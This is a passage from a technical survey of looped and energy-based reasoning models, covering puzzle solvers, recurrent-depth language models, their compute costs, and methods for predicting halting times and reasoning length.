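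This is compatible with the large reduction in computation from early stopping. If every puzzle, easy or hard, took exactly 6 iterations, stopping there instead of running for 64 would cut computation by a factor of 10.7. With a limit of 12 iterations, the same rule would cut it only by a factor of two. The size of the reduction therefore depends heavily on the fixed limit, and a large reduction doesn't show that harder puzzles get more computation.

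However, the EBR's runs do vary in length. When every run has exactly 8 iterations, the network solves 92.0% of the puzzles. With early stopping, it solves 99.4% using 5.6 iterations on average. Most runs must therefore stop early while a minority continue well past 8 iterations, and a median doesn't show that minority. The EBR's computation is adaptive, but it takes about as long on a typical high-rated puzzle as on a typical low-rated one.

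Hoover and colleagues note that the EBR's median compute is close to its minimum in every group. The noise may be one reason for this minimum, because it is strongest at the start of a run and could keep the gradient above the threshold for the first few iterations, even on an easy puzzle.

Nearly constant computation isn't a fault in itself, because a network that solves hard puzzles in as few steps as easy ones may have learned a good method. The puzzles that are hard for the network may also not be the ones with high difficulty ratings. CRAM's search, by contrast, makes one small change at a time, so it uses more computation when a puzzle needs more trial and error.

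CRAM still matched the EBR's best accuracy with 282 times fewer FLOPs per puzzle. The difference in running time could be smaller, because Hoover and colleagues' count excludes comparisons and random number generation, both of which CRAM's search uses heavily.

### What a high Sudoku score shows

Wang and colleagues presented HRM's results on Sudoku and mazes as exceptional performance on complex reasoning tasks. Hoover and colleagues argue that a high score on these puzzles shows only that a model has learned a few rules about pairs of cells. Their best evidence is the hand-written energy that gives every clash the same weight and solves every Sudoku test puzzle.

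That weight encodes the rules, but the search program that Hoover and colleagues wrote finds the solutions. TRM and the EBR have a harder task, because they have to learn both the rules and how to find solutions from examples. Their scores are therefore evidence of a learning ability that CRAM's score doesn't test. The criticism still applies to comparisons between models, though. If a table of pairwise rules and a simple random search are enough for a perfect score, the gap between 99.4% and 99.9% is weak evidence of which design would do better on a harder problem.

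CRAM also receives more help than its rivals on some tasks. For Maze-Unique, costs by design apply only between cells in the same 3×3 window and are the same everywhere in the maze, which leaves 18 weights to learn. For the queens puzzle, the cost of a pair depends only on the relative position of the two squares. The Sudoku model has no such information about positions, but training relabels the digits at random before every update, which teaches the model that they are interchangeable. The designers also chose different starting boards and halting rules for mazes and Sudoku. The speed comparison is therefore between a model whose form suits these puzzles exactly and networks that can represent many other kinds of problem.

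### When the visible cells are not enough

CRAM in its basic form solves none of the Maze-Hard test mazes, because its energy has nowhere to store each cell's distance from the goal.

Hoover and colleagues therefore added a hidden layer with one number zᵢ for each open cell. Each update replaces zᵢ with the sum of its neighbours' values divided by m, where m is a learned number greater than 4. At the goal, the sum includes an extra 1. Because no cell has more than four neighbours, the largest error after an update is no more than 4/m times its previous size. Since m is greater than 4, the update is a contraction with a single fixed point. With m = 5, the largest error falls by at least 20% each time. At the fixed point, the values get smaller with distance from the goal, and a second descent uses them to choose a path.

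This version has 29 weights and trains in about half a minute. In each of three training runs, it solved 999 of the 1,000 test mazes and stopped at a wrong answer on the same one. That maze has a six-cell dead end along the border, next to the correct path. The learned costs make these cells support one another, so the search never removes them, which makes the final board a spurious attractor.

The EBR matched the recorded path in 87.4% of Maze-Hard mazes with one run and in 88.3% with five. Part of CRAM's lead comes from learning which of the equally short paths the dataset records. The mazes that Hoover and colleagues used for development each had at least 512 such paths, and a fixed order of directions determines which one is recorded. The weights in CRAM's hidden layer can learn this pattern. When Chen and colleagues accepted any shortest path, the EBR's single-run score rose to 94.1%.

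The hidden layer also depends on its designers knowing what the puzzle requires. When they replaced the fixed input at the goal with a learned input for each type of cell, the model failed all 300 attempts on development mazes. In ARC-AGI, each task has its own rule, so nobody can design the right hidden quantity in advance. Hoover and colleagues expect their basic energy to do poorly on these tasks, and they say that learning such quantities without prior knowledge of the task is an open problem. An EBR learns its own hidden state and might be better suited to these tasks. So far, Chen and colleagues have tested it on four kinds of puzzle, and hand-written versions of CRAM's energy can solve three of them.

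## Language models that iterate before each token

CRAM and the Energy-Based Reasoner have so far solved only puzzles, but other groups have built language models on a similar principle. These models apply a block of layers repeatedly to their hidden state before writing each token. Like a chain of thought, this gives the model more computation, but the extra steps produce no text. Energy-Based Transformers also take several steps per token, but they adjust the prediction instead of the hidden state, following the gradient of an energy function.

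### Deep equilibrium models: a gradient from the end point alone

In 2019 Shaojie Bai, Zico Kolter and Vladlen Koltun introduced the deep equilibrium model, which replaces a stack of layers with the fixed point of a single update. Given an input x, a numerical solver searches for a state z that the update f leaves unchanged, so that f(z; x) = z. The model therefore has no set depth. They tested it on language modelling, years before the recent puzzle-solving models.

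Training a loop normally means storing the state after every step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Bai, Kolter and Koltun avoided this with implicit differentiation, which needs only the final state. Suppose the update is f(z) = az + w, where w is a trainable weight and a is between 0 and 1. The fixed point satisfies z* = az* + w. If w changes slightly, both sides have to change by the same amount, so

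dz*/dw = a · dz*/dw + 1, which gives dz*/dw = 1/(1 − a)

This calculation doesn't involve the path to the fixed point, so it uses the same amount of memory whether the solver took 5 steps or 500. Working backwards through every step would give 1 + a + a² + …, which adds up to the same number.

In a real network, a becomes a large matrix of derivatives, and dividing by 1 − a becomes solving a system of linear equations, which needs its own solver. A common shortcut keeps only the first term of the sum. In the example, this gives a derivative of 1, when the true value is 2 for a = 0.5 and 10 for a = 0.9. In a network, the shortcut can get the gradient's direction wrong as well as its size.

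### A recurrent-depth model with 3.5 billion weights

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped language model, later known as Huginn, without a fixed-point solver. Two layers encode the text, four layers form the loop, and two more turn the loop's final state into a prediction. The state starts as random numbers, and each pass through the loop also takes the encoded text as input. With 32 passes, the model has 132 effective layers.

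During training, the model ran a random number of loops on each sequence, usually fewer than the average of about 32 but occasionally many more. Gradients passed back through only the last eight loops, which kept memory use constant. Training on 800 billion tokens took about as many FLOPs as training an ordinary transformer with 32 billion weights.

The benefit of extra loops depends on the task. SciQ tests science facts, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage, and MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects. Guessing scores 25% on each.

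| Loops | SciQ | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 43.5% | 23.4% |
| 8 | 92.1% | 58.5% | 25.3% |
| 16 | 93.9% | 64.7% | 31.3% |
| 32 | 93.5% | 65.2% | 31.4% |

After 8 loops, SciQ accuracy is close to its maximum, while MMLU accuracy is still at chance. Going from 16 loops to 32 adds less than one point on any of the three benchmarks. The model solved none of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with one loop and 35–42% with 32, depending on how strict the scoring is about answer format.

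Geiping and colleagues also trained a version without the loop on 180 billion tokens. It solved about 2% of GSM8K problems, while the looped model solved about 10% after the same number of tokens. The two models have the same number of weights, but the looped one uses far more computation, so the comparison doesn't show that looping is the best use of that computation.

They also tested OLMo-2-32B, an ordinary transformer with 32 billion weights, after it had trained on 800 billion tokens, the same number as Huginn. Training the two took a similar number of FLOPs, so a rough comparison is possible. OLMo-2-32B scored 59.5% on MMLU, nearly twice Huginn's score. The two were level on GSM8K at about 28% without worked reasoning, and Huginn solved more programming problems (23% compared with 18% on HumanEval). The training texts differed, so the architecture may not explain all of this. But the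 pattern is plausible, because a model with nine times as many weights has more room to store facts.

### Whether harder tokens get more loops

Huginn can also choose the number of loops for each token. After each loop, an exit rule compares the model's next-token probabilities with those from the previous loop. If their KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is below 0.0005, the model stops and writes the token. The rule needs no extra training. Early exits changed the model's score on MTBench, a test of conversation, from 5.63 to 5.56, and its GSM8K accuracy by about one percentage point.

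During training, every token in a sequence got the same number of loops, but the state settles faster for some tokens than for others. Questions on moral scenarios took 3.5 more loops per token on average than questions on high-school mathematics. In one unsafe request, the state settled most slowly around the words "really wrong".

The number of loops therefore depends on the text, but these results don't establish that harder text gets more loops. A prediction can also stop changing early because the model has settled on a mistake. A more direct test would compare the loop at which each token exits with the loop at which its prediction first becomes correct.

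### Attractor Models: a proposal and a solver

Huginn's training does not require the state to settle. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, returned to the deep equilibrium approach and trained their Attractor Model at an approximate fixed point. An ordinary transformer, the backbone, proposes an output for each token. A second, usually smaller transformer refines this proposal over repeated steps, receiving the original again at each one. The solver uses Anderson acceleration and stops when the residual is small relative to the state or when it reaches a step limit.

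Starting from a good proposal makes the fixed point easier to find. In a test with 60-million-weight models, a deep equilibrium model reached a perplexity of 42.2 and needed 14.6 iterations on average, while the Attractor Model reached 34.1 with 8.4 iterations. The Attractor Model's training used the one-step gradient shortcut. The full implicit gradient lowered perplexity by only another 0.14, but it used 4.8 times as much memory and took 2.7 times as long per training step.

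The largest Attractor Model for language has 770 million weights. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad compared it with ordinary transformers and with Parcae, a looped model from Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026). Lambada tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and Core and Core-Extended combine scores from many benchmarks.

| Model | Weights | Validation perplexity | Lambada perplexity | Core | Core-Extended |
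|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 770 million | 13.08 | 22.37 | 22.4 | 14.2 |
| Parcae | 770 million | 12.49 | 19.71 | 25.1 | 15.2 |
| Attractor Model | 770 million | 12.09 | 15.21 | 26.8 | 15.4 |
| Transformer | 1.3 billion | 11.95 | 17.26 | 25.5 | 15.9 |

The 770-million-weight model did better than the 1.3-billion-weight transformer on Lambada and Core, although the transformer trained on twice as many tokens. The transformer did better on the other two measures, so the abstract's claim that the smaller model outperforms it is true for only two of the four. The Attractor Models needed 25–31% fewer training FLOPs than Parcae models of the same size.

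These models gain little from their solver after training. At every size, quality peaked with a single solver step, and the backbone's proposal was nearly as good with none. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this equilibrium internalization, meaning that the backbone learns during training to propose something close to the fixed point. The refinement therefore helps mainly during training, as did most of the repetition that benefited HRM on ARC-AGI. This also leaves little use for adaptive computation, because a model that finishes in one step doesn't need more steps for a hard token.

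They argue that training at a fixed point is stable because the factor 1/(1 − a) grows very large as a approaches 1, which creates a barrier against updates that don't converge. However, the one-step shortcut leaves out this factor, so the argument can't directly explain why their language models are stable.

The paper's puzzle results are in doubt because Movahedi and colleagues obtained 71.4% on Sudoku-Extreme when they tried to reproduce the 91.4% it reports for a model with 27 million weights. The puzzle model has no backbone and approximates the gradient differently, so the discrepancy is not direct evidence against the language results.

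### Fixed points, orbits and drift

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether looped language models settle. They ran four models for 128 loops on 256 GSM8K problems and measured how far the state at each loop was from the final state. Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model that other researchers had converted into a looped model all settled quickly. Ouro, a ByteDance model that applies 24 layers four times, kept drifting.

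Even after the model settles, every layer still changes the state, and the last layer returns it to where the loop began. The state at the start of the loop is therefore a fixed point of the whole loop, and the state follows the same closed path each time. Each loop also tends to repeat the stages of an ordinary transformer, with most of the refinement of the next-token prediction happening in the later layers.

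Geiping and colleagues noticed that some tokens' states circled in an orbit or slid steadily in one direction from loop to loop. Such tokens seem rare. Blayney and colleagues classified only about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens on GSM8K this way, or 0.14% with the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used. But Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds by eye, and their test for a fixed point is loose. A token passes if its state stays within about 18° of its final direction for at least 90% of the loops the test covers, so a small orbit would count as a fixed point.

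Whether a model settles depends partly on how much of the old state each loop carries over. Prairie and colleagues separate the update into a linear part and the rest:

h(t+1) = A·h(t) + B·e + R(h(t), e)

Here h is the state, e is the encoded text, and R contains the attention and feed-forward layers. If A enlarges the state in some direction, repeated loops can make the state explode. In the Parcae experiments, the training runs that failed had a learned A whose largest multiplier was at least 1. Parcae keeps every multiplier in A below 1, and it trained successfully at all five learning rates tested, while the unmodified design did so only at the lowest.

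A model that doesn't settle can get worse when it runs for longer. In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that Ouro solved 75.2% of GSM8K with the four loops it was trained for, but 58.2% with eight. Fine-tuning it with random loop counts and a penalty on updates that amplify small disturbances reduced this drop but did not remove it. The model then scored 82.0% with four loops and 74.5% with eight, compared with 80.1% and 60.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. The same method made a small network for adding four-digit numbers perfectly accurate at every loop count they tested.

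Stability alone doesn't make longer runs useful either. Prairie and colleagues trained Parcae models with averages of 2 to 12 loops and tested them with up to 24. The loss after T loops closely followed

L(T) = L∞ + Z·exp(−zT/μ)

where μ is the average number of loops in training, and L∞, Z and z are fitted constants. The improvement levels off when T is near μ. Equilibrium Reasoners, by contrast, still gained 6.6 points on Sudoku-Extreme when they ran for four times their training limit. For language, developers so far have to pay for useful depth during training.

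### What one more loop is worth

Running a block of layers four times costs about as much as running four different blocks once, but the model has fewer weights to learn with. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the difference by training 116 models with 1, 2, 4 or 8 loops. All had 20 effective layers, so models of the same width used about the same computation per token. They fitted one formula to the results, in which the effective number of weights is

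N = N_once + r^φ · N_rec

N_once counts the weights outside the loop, N_rec counts those inside it, and r is the number of loops. φ would be 1 if repeating a block were as good as adding new ones, and 0 if repetition added nothing. The fitted value was 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53. A block of 100 million weights that runs four times is therefore equivalent to about 189 million weights, but takes as much computation as 400 million. In the paper's example, a looped model with 410 million weights matches an ordinary one with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as an ordinary one with a billion.

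The gap persisted in a test with about 20 times the computation of the biggest runs in the main experiment. There, a four-loop model's loss was 0.061 higher than an ordinary transformer's, which corresponds to about 6% higher perplexity.

The value of φ depends on the design. Carrying two parallel copies of the state between loops, a technique called hyperconnections, raised it to 0.65. Passing gradients back through only the later loops, a common way to save computation, lowered it to 0.38. This still improved the loss, because the saved computation was used to train on more tokens. A lower loss therefore doesn't prove that the loop has become more useful.

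Prairie and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about looping because they hold the number of weights constant. A developer with a fixed amount of computation can then either add loops or train on more text. For a model with 370 million weights trained with 1.28 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the best looped version scored 20.1 on Core and a version without loops scored 18.1. With a quarter of that computation, the version without loops scored higher, 16.8 to 15.2. According to their fits, the best way to use ten times the computation is to have about 2.5 times as many loops and 6 times as many tokens. Those factors multiply to 15 instead of 10 partly because only a third of the layers are in the loop, so doubling the loops doesn't double the computation.

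Together, the two studies suggest that looping makes sense when memory limits the number of weights, as on a phone. If memory is plentiful, adding new layers usually lowers the loss more than looping does for the same computation. A *mixture of experts* model has many blocks of weights but uses only a few for each token. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) explains that this design adds weights without adding computation, while looping adds computation without adding weights, so a model can combine them.

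These comparisons mostly measure how well models predict text, and reasoning might benefit more from looping. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models on mathematical word problems and simple reasoning tasks, but their models may have been too small to show one.

### The cost of uneven depth

Companies that serve language models process many users' requests in one batch, because loading the weights from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic for a single token. Standard batching software requires every token in the batch to go through the same operations, so it can't handle a batch in which one token exits after two loops and another needs four. Removing the finished token reduces the arithmetic but may save hardly any time, since the processor still has to load the same weights for the remaining tokens.

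Attention also complicates early exit. The model caches each token's keys and values for later tokens to attend to, and in a looped model these differ from loop to loop. A token that exits after two loops leaves no entry for loops three and four. The software can copy the token's last entry into the empty places, or keep one entry per layer and overwrite it at every loop. Huginn works with a limited number of entries that later loops reuse, and Geiping and colleagues found no loss of quality on MTBench or GSM8K.

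In *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026), Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis built a system that forms a new batch after every loop, so other users' tokens can take the places of those that have exited. It makes each exit decision one loop early so the processor doesn't wait for the next batch. On one H100 processor, Ouro generated 1.32 to 1.53 times as many tokens per second as it did with four loops for every token, and Huginn generated 1.30 to 1.37 times as many as it did with a fixed 16 loops. The comparison didn't include an ordinary transformer, so these gains don't show that a looped model is cheaper to serve than an ordinary one.

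If tokens exit Ouro's loop after 2.5 passes on average instead of 4, generation can be at most about 1.6 times as fast, because nearly all of the model's computation is in the loop. Exiting early doesn't speed up prompt reading, which took between 3.7% and 36% of processor time in these tests. At 36%, a 1.6-fold gain in generation speed becomes a 1.3-fold gain overall.

Running every loop for each token takes more memory as well as more time. Schwethelm and colleagues considered a 20-layer transformer with 1.1 billion weights that runs its middle 16 layers eight times. They calculated that each token would need 6.4 times as many FLOPs as it would if those layers ran once. With 4,000 tokens of context per user and a cache entry for every loop, an 80-gigabyte processor could handle 16 users at once instead of 105, and each user would wait longer for every token.

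None of these studies establishes whether any deployed frontier model works this way. They test looped research models with at most 3.5 billion weights. Variable response times or effort settings wouldn't settle the question either, because a model that writes a chain of thought can have both. Blayney and colleagues warn that moving reasoning from text into hidden states makes it harder to interpret and control, and call for more research on this before anyone deploys such systems at scale.

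## Predicting how long a run will take and how accurate it will be

A service that lets each query run until it settles has to plan processor time without knowing how much each query will need. To help with this, an operator could forecast how many more steps a particular run will take, how running times are spread over many queries, or how many more answers would be right with a larger budget. These forecasts need separate treatment because an operator may know that about 5% of puzzles run past 256 iterations without knowing which ones.

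### How many steps one query still needs

The length of a run is easy to predict once the state is close to an attracting fixed point, because each update then multiplies the residual by roughly the same factor *a*. An operator can estimate *a* by dividing one residual by the one before. If the residual falls from 0.080 to 0.072, *a* is 0.9, and reaching a threshold of 0.001 will take about 41 more updates. When *a* is near 1, a small error in the estimate changes the forecast substantially. If *a* is really 0.92 in this example, the run needs 52 more updates instead of 41.

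Before the state enters a basin, the residual can be useless for prediction. Suppose the state is a pair of numbers, u and v, and each update halves u and multiplies v by 1.1. Starting from u = 1 and v = 0.001, the residual roughly halves at each step and falls below 0.001 after nine steps, so the run seems to be settling at (0, 0). But v keeps growing and reaches 1 after 73 steps. If v starts at 0.000001 instead, it takes 145 steps to reach 1, although the two runs have almost identical residuals at the start. The bound that Huang and colleagues derive from the residual avoids this problem only by assuming that the state is already in a basin where the update contracts.

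Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai (2012), in *The Chaos Within Sudoku*, studied this wandering phase in a solver that needs no training. They translate a puzzle into true-or-false variables, one for each digit in each cell, and a list of clauses that must all hold. Each variable becomes a number between −1 (false) and +1 (true), and each clause m has a penalty Kₘ that is zero when the clause holds. The state moves continuously downhill on the energy

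V = Σₘ aₘKₘ²

while the weight aₘ of each clause grows at the rate aₘKₘ. A clause that stays violated therefore gains weight until the slope pushes the state out of any local minimum. If a solution exists, the solver reaches it from almost every starting state.

Because the weights keep changing the energy surface, the usual argument that a descending state can't wander doesn't apply. On hard puzzles the state moves chaotically for a long time before it reaches the solution, which physicists call transient chaos. Partway through, two runs that started from nearly the same state can have different digits in the same cell, and a map from starting state to digit develops a fractal pattern.

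Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai ran each puzzle from about 10,000 random starting states and recorded the share p(t) that were still unsolved at time t, in the solver's own units. For large t, this share falls at least exponentially, and they fitted

p(t) ∝ e^(−κt)

The constant κ is the escape rate, and η = −log₁₀κ measures a puzzle's hardness. The average η was 0.82 for puzzles that a Sudoku website rated easy, 1.44 for medium, 1.78 for hard and 1.81 for absurd. The hardest puzzle tested, known as Platinum Blonde, has an escape rate of 0.00026 and an η of 3.58. At that rate, half of the remaining runs finish about every 2,700 time units, compared with every 4.5 units for an average easy puzzle.

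The number of clues predicts difficulty less well. Puzzles with 17 or 18 clues had an η between 1.2 and 2.4, so they were easier for this solver than the hardest puzzles with 21 or 22 clues.

An escape rate gives the odds that a run will finish soon, but it can't predict when a particular run will end. Under exponential decay, those odds don't depend on how long the run has already lasted, so a Platinum Blonde run that has gone 5,000 units without settling still has a 50% chance of needing at least 2,700 more. If the rate held from the start, a tenth of the runs would finish within about 400 units and another tenth would take more than 8,900. Measuring the rate this way also takes thousands of runs, far more work than solving the puzzle once.

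The difficulty of a puzzle also depends on the solver. *Toward a Universal Characterization of Sudoku Puzzle Difficulty* (2025) compares the escape rate with a measure called Nishio Human Cycles, which puts the website's hard and absurd puzzles in its top class. The escape rate puts all but one of them in the medium class. Huang and colleagues found that their network solves some puzzles that are extremely difficult for a conventional solver and fails on some that are easier for that solver. By contrast, CRAM's computation rose steeply with the rated difficulty.

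In networks with a learned halting rule, the length of a run also reflects how the network was trained. In *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, Sapunov (2026) trained a network that applies one transformer layer to a Sudoku up to 18 times. When trained without a penalty on running time, the network averaged 17.1 steps and solved 56.9% of puzzles. With a small penalty, introduced gradually, it averaged 11.4 steps and solved 57.0%, so a 17-step run without the penalty doesn't show that the puzzle needs 17 steps.

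An escape rate would also be an incomplete description of most settling networks. Unlike the continuous-time solver, a looped network can settle permanently on a wrong grid. The share of unsolved runs would then level off at the share of starting states that lead to such spurious attractors.

### Heavy tails and restarts

If running times have an exponential tail and 10% of runs are unfinished at time t, then 1% are unfinished at 2t. The running times of some search programs have much longer tails. In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) studied programs that guess a value, continue until they reach a contradiction, and then backtrack. They made the programs break ties between equally promising choices at random and ran them 10,000 times on the same problem.

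One problem was to complete an 11×11 Latin square, a grid in which each symbol appears once in every row and column. Half of the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were still unfinished after 100,000. As more runs were added, the median stayed at 1, but the average kept jumping because a single long run could outweigh thousands of short ones. In a school timetabling problem, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% were unfinished after a million.

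Gomes and colleagues model such times with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which

P(time > x) ≈ Cx^(−α), with 0 < α < 2

If α is 0.5, reducing the unfinished share to 1% takes 100 times as long as reducing it to 10%, rather than twice as long. For α of 1 or less, the distribution has an infinite mean. A finite problem's average running time can't be infinite, but it can depend almost entirely on very rare runs.

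Heavy tails don't occur on every problem. In *Statistical Regimes Across Constrainedness Regions* (2005), Gomes, Fernández and colleagues found them on random problems with few constraints. As they added constraints, all the runs became long and the heavy tail disappeared. Heavy tails come from the dead ends that a program enters after a wrong guess. Suppose that the chance of a dead end at least d levels deep is (1/2)ᵈ, and that exploring it takes 4ᵈ steps. The chance of needing at least x steps is then x^(−0.5), which is a power law. It arises because deeper dead ends are exponentially rarer but take exponentially more steps to explore. On the heavily constrained problems, deep dead ends were no longer exponentially rare.

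Restarts can remove the long tail. In the Latin square example, if the program gives up after one backtrack and restarts with new random choices, each attempt succeeds at least half the time. Only about one run in a million would need more than 20 attempts. *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (2022) proves that restarts are effective for all long-tailed distributions. They don't help when the tail is purely exponential, because a new run is no closer to finishing than the old one. Breadth scaling, a parallel form of restarting, helps looped networks for a similar reason.

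Run times across different queries can have a long-tailed distribution even if the run time of each query has an exponential tail. Suppose that 99% of puzzles have a half-life of 5 time units and 1% have a half-life of 2,700. After 100 units, almost 1% of the puzzles are unfinished, and nearly all of those are hard ones. *Order-to-chaos transition in the hardness of random Boolean satisfiability problems* (2016) reports that hardness varies more smoothly than this among random logic formulas of the same size and density. It follows a roughly bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale, so typical search times have a skewed, lognormal-like distribution.

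### When halting times follow a universal curve

The halting times of some iterative methods vary in a predictable way. Sagun, Trogdon and LeCun (2015), in *Universal halting times in optimization and machine learning*, ran several methods on many random problems and rescaled the halting times to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a given method, the rescaled times often had nearly the same distribution, even when the random inputs were drawn from different distributions.

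One experiment ran gradient descent on a sphere, using a random energy function from the physics of disordered magnets. Each run stopped when the gradient became small, as in an Energy-Based Reasoner. For three kinds of random coefficients, runs took 192 or 193 steps on average, with a standard deviation of about 80. The distribution of run lengths was equally skewed each time and close to a Gumbel distribution. If it were exactly Gumbel, 99% of runs would finish within about 440 steps. These runs stop at a local minimum, so the distribution doesn't predict whether they have found the best answer.

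Only the shape of the curve is universal, so an operator would still have to measure the mean and the spread for each system. In another experiment, training a small network took an average of 2,929 steps on images of handwritten digits and 4,223 on random noise, although the rescaled curves were similar.

Universality can also fail. Sagun and colleagues tested the conjugate gradient method, a standard way to solve linear equations, on problems with 500 unknowns. They built each problem by multiplying a random matrix with 500 rows by its transpose. With 544 columns, three kinds of random entries gave almost the same curve. With 500 columns, rare slow runs became much more prominent, and real and complex entries gave clearly different curves. Mathematicians have proved universality for only a few algorithms, and the rest of the evidence comes from experiments like these.

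Paquette, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2020) proved a stronger result in *Halting Time is Predictable for Large Models* for gradient methods that fit a linear formula to random data. As the numbers of data points and variables grow in proportion, the halting time converges to a single number and practically stops varying between problems. The squared gradient is then effectively an average over very many independent directions, each shrinking at its own rate, so random differences cancel out. The proof assumes that the data are independent of both the noise and the true coefficients, and that the distribution of shrinkage rates approaches a fixed limit.

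These conditions differ greatly from those of a Sudoku network. A linear fit has no wrong local minima, whereas a puzzle run can depend on which of several basins the state enters, and that effect doesn't average out. A system may also receive inputs that aren't random, including ones designed to prolong its computation.

### Extrapolating accuracy to a larger budget

It is possible to forecast accuracy without knowing which puzzles will finish. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy on Sudoku-Lite, their sample of 2,048 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, with one starting state per puzzle. The table shows the share of wrong answers when the network runs for the maximum number of iterations on every puzzle, and when its halting head can stop a run early.

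| Maximum iterations | Errors without halting | Errors with halting | Average iterations with halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.7% | 16.0% | 5.4 |
| 64 | 9.1% | 9.9% | 10.9 |
| 256 | 5.4% | 6.3% | 23.8 |
| 1,024 | 3.9% | 4.7% | 58.7 |

Without halting, the first two fourfold increases in iterations each multiplied the error rate by about 0.59. If the third had done the same, the error rate would have fallen by 2.2 percentage points to 3.2% at 1,024 iterations. It actually fell by 1.5 points to 3.9%. The difference is only about 15 puzzles, so chance may explain some of it.

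There is also good reason to expect a shortfall, because runs slowly approaching a correct answer eventually finish while runs stuck at spurious attractors don't, so stuck runs make up a growing share of the errors. The number of stuck runs is hard to estimate from the early results. A curve that levels off, fitted to the first three error rates, has an eventual minimum of about 0.7% and still predicts 3.3% at 1,024 iterations. Forecasts for 4,096 iterations range from 2.3%, if the early rate of improvement returns, to 3.3%, if the gains keep shrinking as quickly as they did in the last step.

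Even on the optimistic trend, errors follow a power law with an exponent of about 0.4, so cutting them to a tenth would take about 400 times as many iterations. Looped language models tend to level off much sooner, near the average number of loops used in training.

The average of 58.7 iterations with halting can also mislead, because few puzzles need nearly that many. If the 4.7% of puzzles with wrong answers all ran to the limit of 1,024 iterations, they would contribute 48 of the 58.7, and the other puzzles would average only 11. This assumes that the halting head never stopped at a wrong answer, which is too generous, but the other rows of the table support a similar conclusion.

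Raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 adds computation only for puzzles that are still running after 256 iterations. It added 34.9 iterations to the average, out of a possible 768, so on average about 4.5% of puzzles were still running in that range. The same calculation gives about 6.7% between 64 and 256 iterations. Between 4.5% and 6.7% of puzzles must therefore have passed 256 iterations, and they account for at least 79% of all the computation. This assumes only that changing the limit doesn't change when the head stops a run below that limit.

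### When extra iterations do harm

The Sudoku-Lite errors fall at every step, but other networks get worse if they run for too long. Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2022) called this overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. They trained looped networks on small problems, ran them for longer on large ones, and found that the networks' behaviour deteriorated after many iterations. To prevent this, they fed the original problem into every iteration, as most recent looped networks also do. They also trained the network to make progress from partly finished states, which discourages behaviour that works only at a particular iteration number.

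Accuracy declines less in Sapunov's network. The version trained with a penalty on running time solved 52% of its puzzles after the 18 steps it was trained for. Accuracy rose to 66% at about twice that depth, then fell to 64% by the end of a 64-step run. Versions trained without the penalty gained only 4 to 6 points from extra steps and levelled off by step 28. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps of the penalised version would have predicted further gains, so only a longer run would have revealed the decline.

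The best number of steps can also differ between tasks for the same model. Yang and colleagues found that Ouro, which was trained with four loops, did slightly better on GSM8K with two (76.9%), while its accuracy dropped sharply with eight. On MATH500, which has harder problems, it did best with four loops, scoring 59.6%, compared with 54.8% with two and 40.8% with eight. Tuning the loop count on GSM8K would therefore result in too few loops for MATH500.

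Their experiments with four-digit addition suggest two causes of decline. In some designs the state keeps growing until the later layers can no longer use it. In others it stays bounded but settles at a value that gives wrong answers. A residual test would be more likely to detect the first problem than the second.

### Predicting the length of a chain of thought

Language models that write out their reasoning have no residual, so researchers have looked for other signals of how long a response will be. In 2025, *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* reported that a linear probe can partly predict the number of reasoning tokens before the model writes any. The probe computes a weighted sum of the model's activations after the model has read the question. Strengthening or weakening certain directions in the model's activations also changed the number of tokens, apparently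 by changing the probability of the marker that ends the reasoning. The experiments mainly used Qwen models.

Some companies charge for reasoning tokens that they don't show to customers. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) trains a model to estimate the number of hidden tokens from the problem and the finished solution. This estimate could help a customer check a bill, but it comes too late for scheduling.

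*Fuel Gauge* (March 2026) also predicts output length from the prompt alone, for models that handle images as well as text. It argues that this is possible because models write more on questions they get right less often. That relationship may not hold for basic mathematics, where *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) concludes that reasoning models seem to use a large, fixed amount of exploration instead of adapting to difficulty.

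Forecasts from the prompt have limited accuracy because the same model can write responses of very different lengths to the same question. Suppose the average length varies between questions with a standard deviation of 3,000 tokens, and repeated responses to one question have a standard deviation of 2,000. Even a perfect forecast of each question's average would explain only 69% of the total variance. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) traces some of the variation between responses to the same question to the first token. Replacing that token with one that usually begins longer reasoning made the rest of the reasoning longer, even when the other opening tokens stayed the same.

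Forecasts made during a response can use what the model has already written. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to estimate the number of remaining tokens throughout a response. These estimates were better than those made at the end of the prompt, in tests of models with 7 to 8 billion weights on seven datasets. When a model wrote "Wait", which often introduces a correction, the estimate rose by more than 70 tokens on average. At other tokens it fell by about 0.7, close to the 1 of a perfect countdown. The jump is sensible, but it shows that the earlier estimate had not accounted for the correction.

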